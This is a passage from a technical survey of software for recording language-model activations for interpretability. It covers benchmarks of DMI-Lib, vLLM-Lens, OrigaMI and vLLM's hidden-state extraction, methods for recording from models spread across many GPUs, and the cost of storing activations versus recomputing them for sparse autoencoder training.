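Hugging Face's option barely slows the computation itself, but it makes the GPU wait for the transfer. The wait adds a lot of overhead in prefill, when the model processes 8,192 tokens in one step, and little in decode, when it processes 64. The version of DMI-Lib without the GPU ring runs its transfers in the background, but its Python callbacks interfere with compilation and CUDA graphs. Slower computation accounts for more than 94% of its overhead in both phases. PyTorch hooks have both problems and are slow in both phases.

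For the complete DMI-Lib, computation accounts for 71% of the small overhead in prefill, so most of the transfer happens while the GPU is busy. In decode, the transfer accounts for 67% of the overhead. The decode figure comes from the last of the ten steps and includes the time to send the data still in the buffer.

The offline tests used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on one H100, with 500 requests from each of two collections of real chats. When every method recorded hidden states and logits, DMI-Lib's overhead was 1.0–3.3%. The best alternative, a hand-written generation loop in Hugging Face's library, averaged 29.1%. With seven hooks in every layer, DMI-Lib's overhead was 0.4–6.8%, compared with averages of 46.9% for PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for NNsight, a library popular with interpretability researchers.

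These percentages probably measure something different from the ones in the table. The project's repository, *DMI*, describes the offline results as throughput relative to a run without recording. If the percentages are losses in throughput, an overhead of 62.3% means the model kept 37.7% of its speed and the job took about 2.7 times as long.

In the online test, requests reached a vLLM server at random intervals, at average rates from one to 256 per second. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 ms. Yu and colleagues summarise the slowdown as about 6% under moderate load, a figure that doesn't apply to a busy server.

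They also split Qwen3-14B across up to four GPUs, where the overhead was 1.7–3.3%.

Writing to disk added little time in the storage test, but the test wrote data at a low rate. A run of 640 synthetic requests on Qwen3-4B took 384 seconds without the database and 403 seconds with the database on disk. Each request had 128 prompt tokens and 500 generated tokens. At 16 bits, the hidden states for all these tokens total about 76 GB, so the disk had to write only about 0.2 GB/s, plus the logits. Recording at 12 GB/s would put a much heavier load on the disk.

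Recording also had a modest effect on GPU memory. On an 80 GB H100 running Qwen3-14B with a 2 GB ring, the largest possible batch fell from 124 to 116 requests when the model was compiled, and from 183 to 180 when it wasn't. The compiled model's steps also took 3.7% longer, which combined with the 6% smaller batch means roughly 10% fewer tokens per second. Overheads measured at equal batch sizes therefore understate the slowdown on a server whose memory is full.

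### When the link is full

A ring buffer can absorb a burst of data, but it only delays the slowdown if data keep arriving faster than they leave. Suppose the hooks produce 100 GB/s and the link carries 63 GB/s. The surplus of 37 GB/s fills a 2 GB ring in 54 ms, and a ring ten times as large in about half a second. After that, the model has to wait for the link.

Yu and colleagues deliberately made the link the limit by running only prefill, the phase that generates activations fastest. With all 325 hooks active, including those for attention patterns from unfused attention, DMI-Lib's overhead was 575–726%. Larger rings only postponed the slowdown. The overhead of PyTorch hooks reached 807%, so careful software helped only a little under these conditions.

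A smaller set of hooks stayed within the link's capacity but still added 13–32% overhead. Most large recordings for sparse autoencoders can run entirely in prefill, so the 2–4% averages from the offline tests, in which the model also spent time generating text, may not apply to them. Overhead in prefill can also be low, as in the single-step test, where it was 1.36%. It depends heavily on how much is recorded and on which machine.

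The simpler of DMI-Lib's two ways to reduce the load is to disable hooks before the run, which removes them from the CUDA graph so that they add no overhead. In tests with different numbers of active hooks, DMI-Lib's overhead ranged from 0.4% to 16.9%, while that of PyTorch hooks ranged from 27.6% to 300.2%.

The other way is to choose what happens when the ring fills up during a run. Under the default policy, the software keeps all the data and pauses the model while it empties the ring. Under the best-effort policy, it stops recording some requests. Users can have it drop the newest requests first, which favours those likely to finish soon, or prioritise requests that match a pattern, such as a certain opening phrase. Before each step, the CPU writes a list of the requests to keep, which the copying kernel reads. The sequence of GPU operations doesn't change, so the CUDA graph remains valid.

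Dropping requests cut the overhead from 692% to 55.8%. The job still took more than one and a half times as long as it would have without recording, although the paper describes inference as unaffected. If the newest requests are dropped first, whether a text is recorded depends on how busy the server was when it arrived, so the recorded data is not a random sample of the traffic. That may be acceptable for debugging a service, but for training a sparse autoencoder on a fixed body of text, it makes more sense to keep everything and let the job run longer.

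### Hooks that change the model's output

Recording can also change what the model computes. A fused kernel may hold an intermediate result at 32 bits, even in a model that stores its activations in the 16-bit format bfloat16. A hook between the fused operations forces the GPU to write the result to memory at 16 bits and read it back. Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so this rounding can change a value by up to about 0.4%, which slightly changes the inputs to later layers.

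Yu and colleagues tested one type of hook at a time on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM and compared the output bit for bit with the unmodified model's.

| Hook location | Output in bfloat16 | Output at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Slightly different | Identical |
| Values, head outputs, attention output | Identical | Identical |
| Attention scores and patterns | Not accessible | Not accessible |
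| MLP input, neurons and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalisation and logits | Identical | Identical |

At 32 bits, hooks on the residual stream and on the normalisation steps within each layer also left the output identical. This fits the explanation, since writing a 32-bit result to memory at 32 bits loses no precision. Queries and keys are a likely place for a difference because Qwen3 normalises them and adds position information right after computing them, and a compiler can fuse these steps.

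Differences this small are unlikely to matter for a probe or a sparse autoencoder. They could matter in a study that compares generated texts with and without recording, because when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a small difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts can then diverge completely. The table covers one small dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference could also change which experts a token goes to, which the test doesn't measure.

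### Later versions and independent evidence

All the DMI-Lib measurements above come from its developers, who tested models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models produce less data per unit of computation, so a recorder with enough bandwidth for a small model on one GPU should keep up more easily with a large dense one. The tests don't show how it would perform on a mixture-of-experts model spread over eight or more GPUs. The *DMI* repository describes the software as a research preview and lists support for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 models in Hugging Face and vLLM, with SGLang support planned.

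Yu, Xiong and colleagues reported similar results for an earlier version in a poster, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Deep Model Inspection*. The overhead for Qwen3-4B on an RTX 4090 was 3.9–6.4% with CUDA graphs and 5.2–9.0% without them.

A later test, ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, is harder to accept. It compares DMI-Lib with vLLM's own hidden state extraction on Qwen3-4B, using prefill on one A100 GPU and leaving out storage overhead. At a batch size of 32, DMI-Lib reduced throughput by 2.7% and vLLM's feature by 41.7%, even though DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data. The advantage was smaller with a single text, where DMI-Lib reduced throughput by 14.0% and vLLM's feature by 20.4%.

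The larger claim conflicts with the hardware's capacity. vLLM's feature saved 37 hidden-state vectors per token, or about 189 KB at 16 bits. Thirteen times as much is 2.5 MB per token. Recording that much at DMI-Lib's speed of 23,995 tokens per second would require 59 GB/s, but the A100's PCIe 4.0 link carries at most 32 GB/s. Some of the data may still have been on the GPU when the timing stopped, or the two figures may describe different settings, so the 2.7% isn't good evidence that such a wide recording can reach host memory at that speed. vLLM's feature needed only 2.8 GB/s, less than a tenth of the link's capacity, so bandwidth can't explain why it lost more than 40% of the throughput.

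*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team working with SGLang, offers some support for the general approach. The team built probes that check the KV cache for corruption while a model is running. (These probes are measuring code, unlike the classifiers described earlier.) A probe fused into the GPU's work and limited to one layer ran under CUDA graphs with no slowdown distinguishable from normal variation. For measurements that needed input or output on the CPU, the team had to switch CUDA graphs off. This agrees with the account of hooks and graphs above, but it isn't a test of DMI-Lib, and the probes check the cache instead of exporting every activation.

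Wei and colleagues also found three faults that a speed test would miss. One probe overwrote its own results from layer to layer, another read uninitialised memory beyond the valid data, and a third monitored a part of the program the model never used. In each case the run finished normally and produced plausible but wrong numbers. They now check that a probe covers the intended layers and that its values have a sensible size before using its results.

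## How are activations recorded from models that span many GPUs?

The largest open models don't fit on one GPU, and some don't fit on one server. *TorchSpec*, a PyTorch post about software for training draft models, puts the weights of Kimi K2.5 at about 575 GB. Like Kimi K2 Thinking, which is in the same family, this model has a trillion parameters. Eight H100 GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total, so the weights leave about 8 GB per GPU for the KV cache, the recorded activations and everything else. Eight H200s leave about 69 GB per GPU.

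Speed is the other problem. Goodfire gives 100 tokens per second as an example of what naive software achieves. At that speed, its 3 billion tokens would take

3 × 10⁹ / 100 = 3 × 10⁷ seconds

or 347 days, slightly less than the "over a year" in the company's post. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang solve both problems, because they can divide a model among many GPUs and process thousands of tokens per second. But they get much of this speed by rearranging the texts, so the tensor at a hook no longer holds one text from beginning to end.

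### How engines rearrange texts

Simple research code puts several texts in a batch, pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest, and waits until the whole batch is finished. Engines instead use continuous batching, which *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes as scheduling a new batch for every pass through the model, so a new request can join as soon as there is room. The engine lays the tokens of all current requests end to end in one tensor, with one row per token. Some rows may come from prompts and others from answers that the model is still generating.

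Engines also split long prompts into pieces and process them over several passes, a technique called chunked prefill. This limits the memory needed for each pass and keeps one long prompt from delaying other requests. The activations for a long prompt therefore arrive in several parts, mixed with those from other requests.

Prefix caching can leave gaps in a recording. If a prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the engine reuses the keys and values in its KV cache and skips the computation for those tokens, so a hook can't record their residual-stream vectors. A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt still works, because vLLM computes that token even when the rest comes from the cache, as *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) notes. For a complete recording, the simplest solution is to turn prefix caching off. Alternatively, the recording software can copy the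 missing vectors from its recording of the earlier text, where they are the same apart from rounding.

Some rows don't belong in the recording. Engines add padding rows to fit a batch to a CUDA graph. When memory runs out, they may also interrupt a request, discard its cache and later compute the same tokens again, which produces duplicate rows.

### Matching each vector to its token

A small example shows how to undo the rearrangement. Suppose an engine processes at most eight tokens per pass and receives three texts, A with five tokens, B with nine and C with four. C begins with the same two tokens as A, and the engine finds them in its cache. The table shows which token is in each row of the tensor. Tokens are numbered from zero, so B3 is the fourth token of B.

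| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B0 | B1 | B2 |
| Pass 2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 | B7 | B8 | C2 | C3 |

The recorded tensor contains only the vectors, without these labels. To recover them, the software needs three pieces of information that the engine keeps for each pass:

| | Requests | First row of each | Tokens already processed or cached |
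|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | A, B | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Pass 2 | B, C | 0, 6 | 3, 2 |

The position of a vector in its text is then

position = row − first row + tokens already processed or cached

Row 4 of the second pass lies in B's part of the tensor, so its position is 4 − 0 + 3 = 7, which makes it B7. Row 7 lies in C's part, and its position is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. No row contains C0 or C1, so the software has to copy the vectors for A0 and A1.

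If a programmer forgets the last term of the formula, the software labels B7 as B4. The run still finishes and every vector is a real activation of the model, so a sparse autoencoder would train normally. Someone would notice the mistake only when they looked up the passages that activate a feature and found the wrong words. The mislabeling would do more harm to a probe trained on a label for each token, or to a draft model, which needs each sequence in order.

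Goodfire's software tags each vector with a sequence ID, a token offset and a chunk index. The company warns that some of SGLang's internal fields, such as the one for sequence lengths, have different meanings in prefill and decode, so code that works in one phase can mislabel data in the other. A simple safeguard is to save the token IDs with the vectors and compare the IDs with the original text.

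### Where the complete vector is

When several GPUs share a model, the place to record depends on how the engine divides the work.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer. Each GPU has some of the attention heads and some of the MLP's neurons, and calculates what they contribute to the layer's output. For an MLP on eight GPUs, the full output is the sum

y = y₁ + y₂ + … + y₈

Each term is a vector of width d, but it includes only the neurons on one GPU. The eight GPUs then exchange and add their terms in a step called all-reduce, which gives each GPU the same complete vector. A hook placed before this step records incorrect values, even though the vectors have the correct width. After the all-reduce, only one GPU's copy needs to be recorded. Recording all eight would have increased Goodfire's 33 TB to 264 TB.

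Neurons, queries and keys stay divided among the GPUs. If eight GPUs run Llama-3.1-8B, each has 1,792 of a layer's 14,336 neurons and four of its 32 query heads. To record them all, the software has to collect the pieces from every GPU and join them in the right order.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a different set of consecutive layers. The residual stream is complete at every stage, and recording one layer involves only one stage. Recording activations for a cross-layer transcoder is harder, because one token's vectors come from several machines at different times and the software has to match them by text and position.

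Expert parallelism places whole experts on different GPUs. Kimi K2 Thinking has 384 experts per layer, so with eight GPUs, each holds 48 of them. The engine sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, then combines the results. The residual stream is complete again after that step, but the neurons of a token's eight chosen experts may be on up to eight GPUs. The engine also groups tokens by expert, so the rows inside an expert are in a different order from the batch. Recording expert neurons therefore requires the routing information to restore the order.

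Activations are easiest to record under data parallelism, because each copy of the model processes different texts and researchers only have to combine the files at the end.

### Recording Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire used its own modified copy, or fork, of SGLang. It chose SGLang over vLLM because it expected to need fewer changes. Each copy of Kimi K2 Thinking ran on a server, or node, with eight GPUs. Two decisions kept the changes small. Goodfire recorded the residual stream after the MLP's output was added, when every GPU had the complete vector, so it didn't need to gather pieces from different GPUs. It also recorded only during prefill, so it didn't have to support CUDA graphs.

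A background thread moved the activations to host memory, much as in DMI-Lib. Another thread split each batch into separate texts, attached the labels, compressed the data and wrote it to disk.

At 14,000 tokens per second on each of ten nodes, the run would take

3 × 10⁹ / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds

or 5.95 hours, which agrees with the six hours that Goodfire reports. That is about 476 GPU-hours. A single node would need two and a half days.

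The speed-up is harder to judge. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would take close to a week on the same hardware, which works out at about 500 tokens per second per node. In its other example, the naive speed is 100 tokens per second per node, at which the job would take 35 days. The improvement is therefore 28-fold over the first baseline and 140-fold over the second. Goodfire doesn't describe the software behind either baseline in the post. It also gives no speed for SGLang without recording, so the overhead of recording is unknown.

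The six hours cover only the prefill pass. If a dataset includes the model's own answers, generating them takes additional time.

### Recording without a fork

Forks are hard to maintain because engines change quickly. Schmitt-Ulms explains that vLLM's library for training draft models, Speculators, used to call the engine's internal functions directly. Its developers had to switch off features such as prefix caching and repair the code as vLLM changed. Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has had its own system for extracting hidden states.

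The extraction system reuses two existing parts of vLLM. During speculative decoding, vLLM passes hidden states from a large model to a draft model. It also has an interface, called a connector, for moving data out of the KV cache. The extraction system adds a dummy draft model that predicts nothing and writes the hidden states it receives into its own section of the cache. A connector then saves them.

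This works because hidden states, like keys and values, depend on the prefix, so the engine can manage all of them the same way. It tracks which rows belong to which request, and the user receives one file per request with the vectors in order. If the engine reuses a cached prefix, the hidden states for that prefix are in the cache too.

Storing the hidden states from four layers of Qwen3-8B takes an extra 32,768 bytes of cache per token, a quarter of what the KV cache takes per token in the 32-layer model from the first section.

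The first connector blocked the engine while it wrote each file. vLLM reports that connectors in general did this at first but have supported asynchronous transfers since version 0.9.0. The current documentation, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, describes a pool of eight threads that write to disk in the background. It also describes an option to save the hidden states of generated tokens, which ProjectDMX had listed as missing.

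Schmitt-Ulms wrote in the original announcement that storing hidden states in the cache made chunked prefill possible, but the documentation says users must disable chunked prefill. Each prompt then has to go through the model in one pass, so the longest prompt determines how much memory a pass needs.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, publishes a different tool, vLLM-Lens. The package page, UKGovernmentBEIS's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, lists version 1.1.0. The plug-in uses PyTorch hooks and separates requests using vLLM's own records. It records the residual stream from only one GPU in each tensor-parallel group, compresses the vectors losslessly and returns them with the reply. Requests in the same batch can use different operations, for example a probe on one text and none on the next. The plug-in supports all four kinds of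 parallelism, but its built-in functions cover only the residual stream.

vLLM-Lens's developers measured how long it took to generate 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older open model from Meta, while recording one layer for all tokens. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, another interpretability library. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. If that means 20% lower throughput, vLLM without recording was about ten times as fast as Transformers.

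The comparison with NNsight used version 0.6.3 and is already out of date. vLLM-Lens's developers found that a forthcoming version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but 1.9 times slower on four. They ran the test on the same cluster where they had tuned vLLM-Lens, which may have favoured it. They expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in audits that mix different operations in one batch.

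They also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-play examples with models of up to a trillion parameters. The last column of the table is the time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model | Parameters | H100 GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120B | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745B | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
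| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

A researcher waits only 2.3 times as long for Kimi K2.5 as for Gemma, but uses 18 times as much GPU time. The test has no NNsight results, because NNsight ran out of memory on several nodes even with small models. The test is small, so it shows that multi-node recording works but gives little indication of the speed of a run with billions of tokens.

### Capture inside CUDA graphs

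*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 redesign of IBM's vLLM Hook that builds the capture into the CUDA graphs by default, instead of relying on Python hooks. It copies the chosen activations into a fixed buffer for each layer, and other code empties the buffers after the forward pass. Users can record hidden states, queries and keys, or change activations during generation. PyTorch hooks remain available for anything else, but they require the slower mode without CUDA graphs. *vLLM Hook v1* describes the decoding overhead as small but gives no measurements.

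Figures for the earlier version come from small models. In a presentation by *vLLM Hook*'s developers, a check for malicious instructions that read the model's attention raised the run time by 1%, from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds. Checking with a second call to the model instead raised it by 9%. In another example, a run that modified activations took 2.7 seconds in vLLM and 25.1 seconds in the Transformers library. This ninefold gap is close to the one vLLM-Lens's developers measured with a different model and task.

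OrigaMI, a research system from the Technion, also works inside vLLM's graphs. Users write small programs, such as a probe, and a compiler inserts them into the model. Before each pass, the engine fills in a table with one bit for each request-program pair. Each program reads the table to find the rows it should process. Different requests in a batch can therefore use different programs without any change to the graph.

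Blum and colleagues tested nine programs on four models, mostly using two A100 GPUs but using eight for a 123-billion-parameter model. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. Changing the activations of one layer in Llama-3.1-8B increased the time between tokens by 1.2% with OrigaMI, compared with 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. These figures apply to programs that do their computation on the GPU. OrigaMI normally sends only a few bytes per request to the host, such as a probe's score, so the test doesn't show how much exporting complete vectors would slow the model.

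Capture inside a graph can fail without an error message. Wei and colleagues tried to reduce a probe's overhead by running it on only one call in 64. The code that chose the calls was written in Python, so it didn't run during graph replay. The probe collected nothing during the workload and added no overhead. It still passed the team's automatic check, because data from the engine's start-up covered all 28 layers.

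*Language Model Security Modules* uses activations to block unsafe requests. If the capture doesn't run, the request fails and the user receives a standard refusal. The system also prevents vLLM from reusing an old compiled graph that lacks the capture code. For a large recording, a similar precaution would be to discard everything captured during start-up and check that the number of saved vectors equals the number of tokens processed.

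### Attention patterns from fused kernels

To record attention patterns, OrigaMI replaces FlashAttention with a modified kernel, FlashInspect, that saves only the large weights.

FlashAttention works through the keys in blocks. For each token, it keeps a running total ℓ of the exponentiated scores, and the attention weight of a key with score s is eˢ divided by the final total. The final total isn't known until the last block, but ℓ can only grow, so a key's provisional weight, eˢ/ℓ, can only fall. FlashInspect saves every key whose provisional weight exceeds a threshold τ. A second kernel then computes the final weights and removes those below τ.

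A token's attention weights in each head sum to one, so at most 1/τ weights can reach the threshold τ. With τ = 0.01, the software saves at most 100 weights per token per head. For the 131,072-token text in the second section, this gives at most 13 million entries per head instead of 8.6 billion. Each entry takes more space than a weight alone because the software also has to save which tokens the weight connects.

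In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000-token prompts, FlashInspect reduced throughput by 5.2%, while recomputing the scores separately reduced it by 19.9%. FlashInspect suits studies of heads that focus on a few tokens. It loses most of the pattern when a head spreads its attention over thousands of tokens, because few weights reach the threshold.

vLLM Hook saves queries and keys and calculates the attention weights afterwards. Ko and colleagues give an example configuration for an 8-billion-parameter model that lists 41 heads and keeps only the query of the last token. The result is one row of each head's attention pattern, so the number of weights grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

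### Tracing single answers

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (April 2026) uses DeepSpeed, a library for running models on several GPUs, and records activations during decoding. At each step, wrappers around the layers save the newest token's vectors. When the answer is complete, the software applies the logit lens to all the saved vectors together.

The memory needed is modest. An answer of 1,500 tokens from Llama 3.1 70B produces

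1,500 × 80 layers × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 2 GB

for each type of activation, or 5.9 GB for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream together. On four A6000 GPUs with 48 GB each, the 70B model generated about 20 tokens per second.

The paper reports a speed-up of up to 41 times for the 8B model, but the baseline reran the model for every layer and reached only 0.6 tokens per second. Most of the tools above already avoid these repeated runs by recording all layers in one pass.

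The paper's measurements should be read with caution. One table's caption still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results. The text gives 75 seconds for a run listed at 61.3 seconds in another table. The paper also claims speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but no average in its tables exceeds 28.5.

Twenty tokens per second is fast enough to study how a model arrives at one answer, but processing 3 billion tokens at that speed would take almost five years.

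### Sending activations to another machine

Writing activations to disk is unnecessary if another program can use them immediately, for example to train a draft model. Version 0.5.0 of Speculators, which vLLM announced in May 2026, uses vLLM's own extraction system and can train a draft model while the large model is still producing hidden states. By default, the two programs exchange files on one machine.

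That arrangement fails when the large model fills the machine. vLLM's *Multi-Node Training* gives the example of Kimi K3, which needs two nodes for extraction alone. It describes an alternative that sends hidden states over the network through Mooncake, a transfer system that Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University originally developed for KV caches. Mooncake works over an ordinary network connection or over RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without using the other's CPU. The original extraction system supported only single-node deployments.

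Mooncake reserves 4 GiB for shared data by default, which is too little for long texts. A text of 131,072 tokens takes 7 GiB if a researcher records four vectors of width 7,168 for each token, so users have to increase the setting for such texts.

PyTorch's TorchSpec uses the same transfer system to train draft models for Kimi K2.5. With suitable hardware, RDMA can put the data directly into the memory of the receiving GPU, without a copy in host memory. The largest reported run processed 6 billion tokens and took 1,500 H200 GPU-hours. It used four vectors per token, which at 16 bits add up to

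6 × 10⁹ × 4 × 14,336 bytes ≈ 344 TB

The software streamed these data from the inference GPUs to the training GPUs and never stored them on disk.

This run also gives a rough check on Goodfire's speed. PyTorch recommends eight GPUs for inference and eight for training, and TorchSpec's *kimi k2.5 eagle3 mla*, the page for another draft model, reports the same even split, with 16 GPUs for each. If half of the 1,500 GPU-hours went to inference and the model processed each token once, eight GPUs handled about 17,800 tokens per second. Goodfire's 14,000 is therefore plausible, and not unusually high, for a model of this size. Every eight inference GPUs require a transfer rate of about 1 GB/s.

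### Do the activations match a reference implementation?

Many researchers treat Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference implementation for open models. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between hidden states from Transformers and those from vLLM can cause a class of bugs in draft models, but gives no measurements.

Developers' published checks compare vLLM with itself. Blum and colleagues found that OrigaMI generated exactly the same tokens as unmodified vLLM when its programs only read activations. *vLLM Hook* describes its hidden states as numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's extraction system. Yu and colleagues also used vLLM as the standard in their bit-for-bit test of DMI-Lib. These results show that the tools don't disturb vLLM, but not how closely vLLM matches Transformers. Comparing tokens is also a weak test, because a small change in the activations often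 leaves the most likely token unchanged.

Some mismatches occur because people mistakenly compare recordings of different things. vLLM saves the last layer's output before the model's final normalisation, so it won't match a recording made after that step. Anyone using vLLM's recording for the logit lens has to apply the normalisation first. Different chat templates, which add the markers between a user's message and the model's reply, can also change the tokens.

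Other differences come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. For example, bfloat16 keeps only eight significant bits, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Tensor parallelism changes the order by splitting sums among GPUs, and using different kernels changes it too. Software often keeps running sums at 32 bits, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

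Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, which changes the model. The vLLM-Lens recordings of GLM 5 were made from an 8-bit version, so they don't exactly represent the 16-bit model. But for some models, the low-precision version is the original. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes Kimi K3's 4-bit weights as native, so a 16-bit copy made from them would not be a more faithful reference.

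The right reference depends on how the activations will be used. A probe that will monitor a deployed model should learn from activations produced by the engine that serves the model, at the same precision. PyTorch makes this argument for draft models. Generating the training data with the serving engine keeps the templates, tokenisation and kernels the same. For a study that others will repeat in Transformers, it makes sense to run a few texts through both Transformers and the recording engine before the main recording and compare the vectors at every layer. Rounding differences should start small and grow gradually through the layers, although a different choice of expert can cause a sudden jump for a single token. A large difference for every token at one layer more likely means the two systems recorded different sites.

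## Is it better to store activations or to recompute them?

Researchers usually train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same text. They can run the model once, save the activations and read them back for each SAE, or they can rerun the model for each SAE and discard the activations after use. Storing requires disks and a fast connection to them, while recomputing requires more GPU time. Two projects from 2024, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, trained SAEs on every layer of a model and made opposite choices.

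### Gemma Scope's stored activations

Lieberum and colleagues saved their 17 PiB for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on hard drives, as raw bytes in files of 10–20 GiB. Reading the data back fast enough was a problem, because an SAE is a shallow network that finishes each training step quickly and then needs more data. In their example, an SAE with 131,072 features took 45 ms per batch on eight TPUv3 chips, which are Google's own AI processors. With 4,096 vectors per batch, 3,584 values per vector and four bytes per value, the trainer reads

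4,096 × 3,584 × 4 / 0.045 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ bytes per second

or 1.2 GiB/s. This agrees with the paper, which puts the requirement for one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at more than 1 GiB/s. Five SAEs that each read the data separately would need five times as much.

To avoid these repeated reads, the team put data servers between the disks and the training jobs. Several jobs share a server, which holds a buffer of batches and replaces the oldest ones as the jobs request more. Each site has several servers, which read separate slices of the data in parallel.

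Jobs run at different speeds because SAEs differ in size and machines sometimes crash. Each job keeps a list of the batches it has processed, and the servers go through the data again if a slow job misses some. Two SAEs may therefore not be trained on exactly the same data in the same order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less controlled. Lieberum and colleagues considered the efficiency gain well worth this drawback.

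Stored activations also let the team retrain any SAE at will, for example with a different penalty on the number of features in use. The paper lists three situations that favour recomputing: limited disk space, slow disks, and a study whose settings are all known in advance, since one run of the model can then supply activations to every SAE at once.

### Llama Scope's buffer and current software

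He et al. generated the activations for Llama Scope while training the SAEs. The model processes some text and puts the activations in a buffer, from which the trainer takes its batches. At each refill, the software adds new activations and reshuffles the buffer. The stored activations never take up more space than the buffer, however long training lasts. Each GPU held a full copy of the model but only part of the SAEs' weights.

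Current software supports both designs, though generating activations during training is common. The Sparsify library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, never saves activations to disk. According to its page, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, this avoids any storage overhead, even for very large models and datasets. The disadvantage is that trying different settings takes longer, because each attempt runs the model again.

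SAELens, another popular library, can generate activations during training or read them from a saved file, although the same page describes it as caching them on disk. Its 2024 code supported both options, and the library now keeps the training code separate from the code that supplies the activations. One SAELens tutorial uses a buffer of 64 batches, each with 16 texts of 256 tokens, which holds 262,144 vectors, or about 1 GB at 32 bits for the tutorial's small model. OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, still starts its training guide by loading a model and a dataset and generating activations from them.

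Tilde Research's *Activault* takes the opposite approach and saves activations to S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, or a compatible service. Several teams can then work from the same recording. It also saves the token IDs, so researchers can look up the text behind each vector without running the model again. Tilde Research tried much faster inference engines, but they saved no time overall because the uploads couldn't keep up.

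Reading from cloud storage can also limit the speed of training. *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in < 30 minutes on 16GB of VRAM*, a post from August 2024, describes an SAE trained on 300 million stored vectors from GPT-2 small. After a roughly tenfold improvement, the software read about 550 MB/s. If each of a vector's 768 values takes four bytes, reading all the vectors at that speed takes about 28 minutes, nearly all of the 30 minutes in the title.

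### What one site costs

Take one site of Gemma 2 9B and 8 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, running the model takes about

2 × 9 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ = 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations

An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 400 trillion, a reasonable speed for well-optimised prefill, the Gemma job takes 100 GPU-hours. Goodfire's 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 32.6 billion active parameters, works out to only 114 trillion operations per GPU per second. At that speed, the Gemma job takes 350 GPU-hours. A dense 9B model should be easier to run efficiently, so the job probably takes between 100 and 350 GPU-hours. If the site is halfway through the model, the software can stop there and save about half the computation.

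The activations take up about 100 TiB, or 110 TB, at 32 bits. BlockEden.xyz's *Akave's Zero-Egress Bet* (2026) reports that Akave, a storage start-up, charges $14.99 per terabyte. If that is a monthly price, as is usual for cloud storage, storing the site's activations costs about $1,650 a month. This is one vendor's price, reported on a blog, and other vendors' prices may differ a lot.

Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that during the GPU shortage that began in 2023, four H100 instances from a large cloud provider could cost nearly $300,000 a month, or about $13 per GPU-hour if each instance had eight GPUs. A price from a shortage is likely to be high, and a high GPU price favours storing activations over recomputing them.

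Let G be the cost of running the model once, S the monthly cost of storage, m the number of months and k the number of separate occasions on which researchers need the activations. Recomputing costs kG and storing costs G + mS, so storing is cheaper when

k > 1 + mS/G

The table applies this to one month of storage. SAEs that train at the same time from a shared buffer count as one occasion.

| Separate occasions | Recompute, 100 GPU-hours per run | Store, 100 GPU-hours per run | Recompute, 350 GPU-hours per run | Store, 350 GPU-hours per run |
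|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,300 | $2,950 | $4,550 | $6,200 |
| 2 | $2,600 | $2,950 | $9,100 | $6,200 |
| 3 | $3,900 | $2,950 | $13,650 | $6,200 |
| 5 | $6,500 | $2,950 | $22,750 | $6,200 |
| 10 | $13,000 | $2,950 | $45,500 | $6,200 |

Storing activations becomes cheaper than recomputing them the third time they are needed if the model runs fast, and the second time if it runs slowly. If GPUs cost a quarter as much, storing becomes cheaper only the seventh time if the model runs fast, and the third time if it runs slowly.

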